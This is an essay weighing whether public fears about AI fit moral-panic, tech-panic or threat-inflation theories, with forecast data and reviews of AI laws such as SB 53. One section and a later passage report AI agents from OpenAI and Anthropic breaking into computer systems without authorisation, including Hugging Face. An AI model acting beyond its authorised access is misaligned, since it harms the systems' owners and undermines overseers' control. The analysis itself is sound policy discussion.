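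AI systems now make forecasts too. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best of them match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual ones. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the researchers' survey question. Language models have no financial stake in the answer, but they learned from what people have written, including both sides of this argument, so their answers are far from independent of one another.

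Two other expert studies produced very different estimates of catastrophic AI risk, and most of the difference probably comes from how each defines a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave most AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.3 percent. The panel's question, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population.

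| Who | What would happen | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Language models | The same | No date | 10% |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2030 and 2050 | 0.3% and 2% |
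| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

All of these estimates are far higher than one in a million. If an existential catastrophe killed everyone, the sceptics' 0.12 percent would mean about 400,000 expected American deaths by 2100, or roughly 5,500 a year. That is a third as many as drunk driving kills and more than 200 times as many as road rage kills. If deaths were spread evenly around the world, the panel's 0.3 percent would mean at least 100,000 expected American deaths by 2030, more than drunk driving would cause in that time.

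Someone who thinks the danger is negligible therefore has to reject the sceptical forecasters' estimate as well as the alarming ones. That isn't unreasonable, because nobody has much practice in telling a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance. But to call the concern baseless, they need an argument about AI that most participants in these studies have not accepted.

### The agents that broke in

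The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which came to light in 2026, are stronger evidence than any forecast. They show that AI agents can do serious things nobody authorised, and that the companies that know them best can't reliably prevent it. Concern about loss of control on this scale is therefore a response to something that has happened, and sceptics can no longer call it a thought experiment, as they could before 2026.

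The incidents show much less about extinction. To kill everyone, an AI system would have to pursue a harmful aim for a long time, avoid or survive attempts to shut it down, obtain a means of mass killing and use it on people everywhere. An agent that breaks into a company's computers has shown that it can get past some barriers, but not that it can keep people from stopping it or that it has any lasting aim of its own. Such break-ins would be likely if AI were eventually going to kill everyone, but also if careless companies were only going to spend years fixing unreliable software. They should therefore raise a reader's estimate of the danger, but not by much.

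They also give researchers something to count, though Waddington's point about rates and amounts applies here too. If companies run ten times as many agents next year and report twice as many break-ins, each agent will be less likely to misbehave, but there will be more victims. The count will also depend on how much the companies choose to disclose.

### Talk and action

Critics usually measure concern by what people say. More than half of Americans in the Yahoo News survey thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought it was likely to advance beyond human control, according to SmarterArticles. If "likely" means more likely than not, those who expect AI to destroy humanity put the risk far above the median researcher's estimate of 5 percent, and by this measure much of the public exaggerates the danger.

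People's behavior gives the opposite impression. SmarterArticles imagines someone reading about the odds of extinction and, within the hour, asking a chatbot to draft an email. Few voters treat AI as a priority, and no AI company has stopped work for long. Past panics often led to much stronger action. In 1897 Brazil sent 8,000 soldiers to destroy Canudos, a religious settlement that, as far as anyone could tell, had broken no criminal law. In the 1950s the outcry over horror comics drove some of their American publishers out of business.

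Whether the response to AI is too small again depends on *p*. Suppose a government will pay $1 million to save a life and is considering a $200 million safety programme, about as much as Canada and Germany have committed to Bengio's LawZero. If the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, the programme would be worth its cost, counting only American lives, if it removed 0.06 percent of the risk. If the chance is one in a million, it would have to remove 59 percent, which no programme could plausibly do.

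A sceptic can answer that people who really expected to die would not carry on as before, so hardly anyone seriously holds the opinion recorded in the polls. That may well be true, but it would mean that people fear extinction much less than the headlines suggest, and that there is much less for any of the three theories to explain.

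## Which theory fits which AI fear

Several AI fears, unlike the fear of extinction, concern things people can count, such as fake videos, layoffs and litres of water. By the end of 2026, the evidence had begun to show that some of these fears were better founded than others, and it supports much of the worry about two of them. Sceptics, however, often explain all of these fears in the same way.

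### Election deepfakes

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (convincing fake audio or video) to an atomic bomb, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

Very little of this happened that year. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected the evidence country by country:

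- In India, researchers found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages.
- In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of deepfakes or other AI disinformation during the general election.
- In the United States, about 6 percent of the false election claims that the News Literacy Project documented involved AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. Making any of the deceptive fakes without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes lies cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that people mostly believe lies that fit what they already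 think.

The best-known American case was a robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire not to vote. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for a dollar. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* says the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, which may have discouraged imitators.

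The 2024 election was also a weak test of AI advertising. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, so campaigns can't have spent much more than $60,000 on such ads that year. The 2026 midterms were a better test. By October, Franz and Ridout (2026) had found in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads* that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the AI ads, and their party did badly.

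Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. He might have won by more without the fakes, so his victory alone is weak evidence that they had no effect, but it is consistent with older research. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on how Americans voted in general elections. The effect could be larger in local races that few people follow. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* describes researchers who are building an archive of AI campaign material, partly to find out.

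Simon and Altay see the alarm as an example of Orben's cycle, in which each new technology revives old worries before anyone has good evidence. That explanation fits well, but ITIF's version fits less well because the forecasts failed before most voters had seen enough deepfakes to get used to them.

*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that experts now also fear voters will doubt things that are real. Checking is hard. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

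### Chatbots and children

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

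Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, had already faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

Parents heard similar alarms about cyberbullying. Magid (2024), in *They Built What?!*, recalls claims that 85 percent of young people had experienced it, when most estimates at the time were in single digits. After he pointed this out, an angry parent wrote to him about the horrific bullying her own child had endured. Magid felt for them both, but replied that one severe case doesn't show how common such cases are.

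The reverse is also true, because a harm can be rare and still injure many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that comes to

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week.

This figure, which covers adults as well as children, shows that a chatbot's replies to people in crisis matter a great deal, even though such conversations are a tiny share of the total. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people in despair will talk to whatever is available.

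The evidence is more reassuring on the wider fear that AI companions will isolate people and replace their relationships. Luccioni and LaCroix cite research suggesting that early anxieties about this are often exaggerated. A critic could therefore be right that most children are fine but still be wrong to dismiss the lawsuits.

Moral panic theory describes fairly well how this fear spreads. Children are the victims, and politicians compete to protect them. But the accused are companies rather than powerless outsiders, and some of the injuries may be real and preventable. Panics can also draw attention to the wrong danger. Magid admits that his 1994 guide to children's online safety left out cyberbullying and concentrated on risks that turned out to be rare. He now recommends a public health approach, which includes spotting trouble early and treating those it harms. For chatbots, that would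 mean focusing mostly on users in crisis.

### Job loss

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. One signatory, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, had called much of the talk about AI "brainless". He told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the progress of AI agents around the turn of the year had surprised him.

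Acemoglu still thought it unrealistic that agents would do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level work within a couple of years, a forecast he attributed to Amodei. But he was confident that AI could do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, and said the disruption would be huge.

About 160 million Americans have jobs, so losing 10 percent of those jobs over a decade would mean losing roughly 1.6 million a year. American employers already lay off or dismiss about that many people in an ordinary month. This comparison makes Acemoglu's figure seem milder than it is, because most people who lose a job today can look for a similar one, while the jobs lost to AI would be gone. However, employers don't have to replace every worker whose job AI could do.

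Current data can't settle a disagreement about the next ten years. Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs by early 2026, which counts against the claim that mass unemployment has begun. That finding is compatible with Acemoglu's forecast, and even with Amodei's if the losses come suddenly.

Amodei's forecast may be a case of threat inflation. He runs a company that sells AI agents, and Acemoglu, an economist with no such product to sell, thinks he has exaggerated the threat's scope and urgency. Acemoglu isn't perfectly disinterested either, since he has a reputation as a sceptic to defend, but he did change his mind about how fast AI was improving.

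The tech panic cycle explains the fear of losing jobs to AI less well than it seems to. People have feared machines at work for centuries, and Magid points out that the Industrial Revolution eventually created far more jobs than it destroyed. But he adds that some workers could not retrain or find suitable work in time. Familiarity with AI also hasn't calmed the workers who use it most.

### Cyberattacks

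In April 2026 Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking that the company would give it only to selected organisations, which could use it to secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing. The announcement was easy to see as advertising.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The warning therefore had good support on one of the two skills a hacker needs. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A sceptic may wonder how dangerous Mythos was if the restriction lasted only two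 months, though those months also gave defenders a head start.

Figures on software flaws are more informative than either side's predictions. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits most of the increase to AI, and says that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, according to the French technology site Clubic. That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means that the number of exploited flaws has doubled too:

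0.014 × 100,000 = 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

Defenders found many of the new flaws first, which helps if someone fixes them. *Infosecurity Magazine* reported in November that Anthropic's public list showed 217 flaws as fixed, while maintainers had been told of 4,866 more. Johansmeyer's RUSI commentary quoted an American army technology chief who thought AI was shifting the advantage to defenders. That may prove true of finding flaws, but the backlog suggests that fixing them takes longer.

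Not every large attack involving AI is evidence for the fear. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 and hijacked an AI tool during the theft. The security executive Ori Segal told *The Jerusalem Post* that the tool belonged to Binance and that the other steps needed no AI.

A successful warning, such as the one about the millennium bug, may look like a false alarm afterwards. Magid, who was at Hewlett-Packard's headquarters on the morning of 1 January 2000, writes that engineers had fixed the vast majority of systems well before midnight, perhaps because of the fuss. Threat inflation gives a reason to be suspicious of Anthropic, which profits from a reputation for powerful models. But the jump in ability was real, and none of the three theories explains this fear better than the evidence does.

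### The race with China

American politicians have warned for years that the country could lose its lead in AI. Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, opposes a freeze on data centres because "we need to keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead".

Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. In December the best Chinese models were still some months behind. Part of China's progress depends on American technology. *The Business Times* reported in November that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

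A lead that has lasted this long is hard to reconcile with claims that the United States is about to fall behind. But a seven-month lead is small, and a comparison of models can't show what either government would do with a superintelligence. An American official who believes that the first country to build one will dominate the world has some reason to worry, whatever the size of the gap.

Threat inflation fits this fear better than it fits any of the other five. The alarm comes from officials and executives, many of whom gain from the policies it supports, and ordinary citizens can't check claims about a rival's intentions. An official who treated both weak and strong Chinese models as proof of danger would be applying the double standard Kaufmann warns about.

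### Data centres, water and electricity

One popular figure for chatbots' water use comes from the *Washington Post*, which worked with researchers at the University of California, Riverside. It reported in 2024 that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 used 519 millilitres, slightly more than a standard bottle. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini chatbot used 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. At that rate, a bottle would be enough for about 2,000 requests.

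The *Post* included the water that power stations use to generate electricity, while Google counted only its own cooling water. Google also has an interest in a low number. These differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000, though, and someone who gives up chatbots to save water would probably save more by taking a shorter shower.

Worries about electricity have a firmer basis. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in December 2024 that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. National averages also don't show the strain on local grids, which is far greater from a few very big data centres than from many small ones spread across a country. Luccioni and LaCroix cite industry estimates that the biggest operators' share of the world's data centre capacity grew from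 around 22 percent in 2018 to 48 percent in 2025.

The bottle-of-water figure for AI's water use is the kind of exaggeration that Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for in a moral panic. But residents who object to a new data centre are usually worried about their own bills, wells and sleep, and they can be right about those even if the water figure is wrong. ITIF's model, in which familiarity with a technology reassures people, is also a poor fit for these residents, because using a chatbot every day doesn't reduce the noise from a nearby data centre.

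### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

People who use each of the three theories complain that fear of catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that made the same complaint and told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Swoboda and colleagues find that the argument depends on two claims. One is that talk of extinction has effects such as attracting investment and giving technology executives more influence over policy. The other is that those effects draw attention away from present harms. They reply that extra investment, for instance, could pay for work on both kinds of problem.

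Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint directly. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

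Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be. The table gives the average change among people who read the extinction headlines, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
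| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, their estimated effects on the immediate-harm measures should be negative. Only one is, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction they would expect three or four to look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. In every group in Study 3, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

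The experiments are good evidence against the idea that one fear simply pushes out another in a person's mind, but much weaker evidence about governments. Participants can rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms. Reading five headlines is also very different from being exposed to years of coverage.

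The limited evidence about institutions doesn't show much crowding out. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news reports on AI risks concentrate on tangible problems, such as misuse, misinformation, and social and environmental harm. When House Democrats met to discuss AI in July 2026, an aide told Guggenheim that the main subjects were jobs, energy and child safety. Extinction was not among them, though this was one meeting of one party, two months before Coxon's resignation.

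Fear of one present harm could also distract from another. Simon and Altay think alarm about election deepfakes diverts attention from fake nude images of women and the intimidation of election officials. They don't measure this, and they concede the alarm may have done some good by making people vigilant.

### The fears and the theories

"None" in the last column means that no theory explains the fear better than the evidence of danger does.

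| Fear | Moral panic | Tech panic cycle | Threat inflation | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election deepfakes | Weak: no clear folk devil | Strong, in Orben's version | Partial: some experts and companies gain from alarm | Tech panic |
| Chatbots and children | Partial: threatened children, but powerful culprits | Partial: echoes older fears about media | Weak | Moral panic in part, with real injuries possible |
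| Job loss | Weak | Partial: an old fear, but heavy users worry more | Partial: fits the fastest forecasts | Threat inflation for those forecasts, otherwise none |
| Cyberattacks | Weak | Weak: the abilities are new and measurable | Partial: the company that warns also sells the model | None |
| Race with China | Partial: a foreign enemy | Weak | Strong | Threat inflation |
| Data centres | Partial: some exaggerated water figures | Weak: using AI doesn't reduce the burden | Weak | None for electricity |
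| Catastrophic AI risk | Weak: no powerless folk devil | Weak: the people who know AI best give warnings | Partial: fits chief executives better than those who resigned | None established, because the size of the danger is unknown |

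## Do AI laws show the marks of panic?

AI laws may be sensible even if people worry too much about AI, because lawmakers can respond calmly to an exaggerated fear. They can also panic about a real danger. Thierer and his allies argue that inflated threats cause public alarm, which then produces bad rules. The last step is the easiest to check, because bills have dates, votes, amendments and penalties.

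### Six marks of a panicked law

In *Panic Policy Making*, Hunter and Brisbin (2007) try to explain why some towns in Canada and the United States ban certain breeds of dog. They define panic policymaking as making new rules quickly amid sudden and excessive fear and anger. It starts with a shocking injury, which the media present as a catastrophe. A small group of officials then adopts a familiar remedy without hearing many alternatives or thinking much about enforcement. Politicians can also manufacture the danger, so a panicked law can begin with threat inflation. Hunter and Brisbin give the Bush administration's case against Saddam Hussein as one example of a manufactured danger.

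Six marks follow from this account:

- **Trigger.** Lawmakers act because of one shocking event.
- **Speed.** The rule takes effect within weeks or a few months.
- **Thin scrutiny.** A large majority approves it after hearing little contrary evidence.
- **Excess scope.** It restricts many people or products that do no harm.
- **Symbolism.** It looks tough but does little to prevent the harm.
- **No review.** Nobody has to check later whether it works.

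None of these marks is conclusive alone. Winnipeg passed Canada's first pit bull ban in 1990, but the city had recorded 28 serious attacks by pit bulls the year before.

### Dangerous dogs and indecent websites

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act is the usual example of a panicked law. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier in Bradford mauled Rukhsana Khan, aged six, who survived. Dogs had attacked several other people, and newspapers were demanding action. Sociology Lens' *Dangerous Dogs Revisited* notes that the Labour opposition supported the government's emergency bill. The House of Commons passed the bill through all its stages in a day, and most of the Act was in force by 12 August.

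The Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 banned four types of dog, including many dogs that had never bitten anyone. Owners had to prove that their dog was not one of these types. Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014, and the High Court called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute", according to *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* (2025). The British Veterinary Association reports that a review after five years found no significant fall in dog bites. Hallsworth (2011), in *Then They Came for the Dogs!*, attributes the Act to a moral panic.

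Even this law has defenders. LCCSA's *Muzzling the menace* (2012) calls it a caricature to describe the law as a knee-jerk reaction, since the government was responding to a real series of attacks and also toughened the penalties for owners of any breed who lost control of their dogs in public. Lodge and Hood's *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies* (2002) found that a single dog bite can, in some political conditions, leave policymakers little choice but to act.

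The American Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send "indecent" material to children online. Senator James Exon, who proposed it in early 1995, showed colleagues a binder of pornography printed from the internet. The Senate approved his amendment that June by 84 to 16, without holding hearings on it. *Time* magazine then published a cover story on "cyberporn", based on a student's study that other researchers soon discredited. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules because they would have suppressed speech that adults had a right to.

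The Communications Decency Act took a year to pass and did not follow any one tragedy. Like the Dangerous Dogs Act, it received little scrutiny and covered too much, so these two marks deserve the most weight when judging AI laws. But both Acts are notorious failures, so we can't tell from them how often a hasty law turns out well.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Among AI measures that have taken effect, Italy's action against ChatGPT most resembles the Dangerous Dogs Act. On 20 March 2023 a bug exposed some users' conversation titles and some subscribers' payment details to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

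A whole country lost access to ChatGPT because of faults that its maker could largely address in a month. But the authority reviewed its decision and set conditions for the service's return. ChatGPT came back on 28 April with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

The Italian authority did this under data protection rules that had applied since 2018, without a new law. Critics of AI legislation often recommend relying on existing law. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then overreaching statutes, and that general law can handle them because "fraud is still fraud". He mainly has courts in mind, and Italy's case suggests that his advice works less well when a regulator with broad powers applies the existing law.

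### California's two attempts

California's SB 1047 moved much more slowly. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and legislators debated it until the end of August. No single event triggered it. Opponents had plenty of chances to speak, and Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight Californian members of Congress intervened.

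The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely, and barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used for training.

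Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He thought regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, though he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He appointed a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. In July Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

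SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Smaller developers of equally large models have lighter duties. Both groups must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

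The Senate's 37 to 0 vote for SB 53 is weak evidence of panic, because it came before Wiener added the rules on catastrophic risk, when the bill was mainly about whistleblowers and a public computing centre. After he added them, legislators spent the final weeks weakening the bill to meet opponents' objections, which lawmakers in a panic don't usually do. They removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident.

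After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original, broader bill. The incident suggests that the law is too narrow for the harm, which is the opposite of the problem with the dog law.

### What critics say about SB 53

ITIF opposed SB 1047 from the start. Its view of SB 53 is more complicated. Omaar (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, published by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, praises the incident reports and the protection for whistleblowers. She thinks the same rules in a federal law could have been "imperfect but genuine progress". She has four main objections:

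- Other states will copy the idea but change the details, so companies will have to comply with many versions.
- The revenue threshold penalises companies for their size rather than their risk, and the computing threshold misses smaller models that are still capable.
- The law makes a national compromise harder, because Republicans will treat it as the position to move away from.
- California can't control developers or misuse in other states.

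Supporters answer that Congress had not acted and that the law gives way if Congress does. They also say that California's rules will work as a national standard, since the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Omaar replies that those companies must still obey every other state's rules.

Omaar's first objection has proved partly right. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted laws based on the same ideas, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on publishing safety plans. But reporting deadlines already differ between California and New York. She gives no estimate of what such differences cost.

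The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They also complained that the bill exempted small developers whose models might be just as dangerous. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that it made leading companies' existing practices a legal duty and so removed the temptation to cut back on safety to compete.

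SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on big companies, which counts against Dickinson's expectation that laws like this entrench them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. A better criticism is that the law is partly symbolic. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, and quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how this weakness came at least partly from lobbying, whereas panicked lawmakers neglect enforcement because they are in a hurry.

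### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain serious risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | RAISE as passed | RAISE as enacted |
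|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars some releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum first penalty | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum repeat penalty | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT was released. Negotiators settled its rules for general-purpose models in a very long session in December 2023, which gives critics some reason to call that part rushed. But the European Parliament didn't approve the Act until March 2024, and the rules for these models took effect only in August 2025.

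All developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a copyright policy. Those who train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these stricter rules based on other criteria, such as a model's abilities or number of users. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so they aren't symbolic. The postponement the Commission proposed in November 2025 was mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring, and it left the core duties for general-purpose models in place.

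### California's law on companion chatbots

The deaths of several young people gave California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, a clearer trigger than any of the laws on catastrophic risk had. The Senate approved it 33 to 3, but it still took most of 2025 to pass, and its duties are fairly modest. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if users might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. They must also remind children at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexual images away from them. The law allows families to sue.

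Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 and, the same day, vetoed a broader bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless the operator could show that certain harms were not foreseeable. He feared that the broader bill would amount to a ban. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that he had signed several new chatbot bills by mid-September 2026. Each may be reasonable, but a legislature that acts on the same fear every year can gradually build up restrictions that it would reject in a single bill.

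### Congress in September 2026

September 2026 was a good test of whether alarm quickly becomes law. Coxon resigned that month, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Reason* magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a new federal department. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards.

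The ban has not become law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. By November Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The original bill is very broad, but whether it is too broad depends on how dangerous the systems it would ban would be.

California moved faster, but only to ask for advice. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on new auditing laws and to recommend, within two months, policies on compulsory outside checks, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. The auditing laws don't require any developer to have an audit.

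The November elections may change this. An NBC exit poll, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), found that AI and data centres had weighed on more than half of voters. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill must still survive a presidential veto. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so a panic would have to spread well beyond one party to produce a law over the president's veto.

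### The effort to block state laws

Opponents of state AI regulation also appeal to fear. After the veto of SB 1047, ITIF warned in *Governor Newsom’s Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024) that conflicting state laws would impede American companies while China advanced, and asked Congress to preempt such laws.

The moratorium on state AI laws that the House passed in May 2025 had several marks of panic. It covered many laws with no obvious connection to China. Supporters put it in a huge budget bill, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it was there. But no shocking event set it off, the House vote was extremely close, and the ban would have expired after ten years. When senators considered the moratorium separately, they rejected it almost unanimously.

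Its supporters kept trying, and that November Republicans looked for another bill to attach it to, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Wiener told The New Republic that the idea was like "a Night of the Living Dead". But the proposals have become more moderate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a plan by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House offered to support federal online safety laws in exchange for overriding state AI laws.

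Fear of China and fear of catastrophe have both produced sweeping proposals that shrank under scrutiny. Supporters on each side would probably call their own proposals prudent and the other side's hysterical.

### Scores

| Measure | Trigger | Speed | Thin scrutiny | Excess scope | Symbolism | No review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous Dogs Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Communications Decency Act | No | No | Yes | Yes | Untested | Partly |
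| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | No | No | Disputed | No | No |
| SB 53 | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | No | Partly | No | Disputed | No | No |
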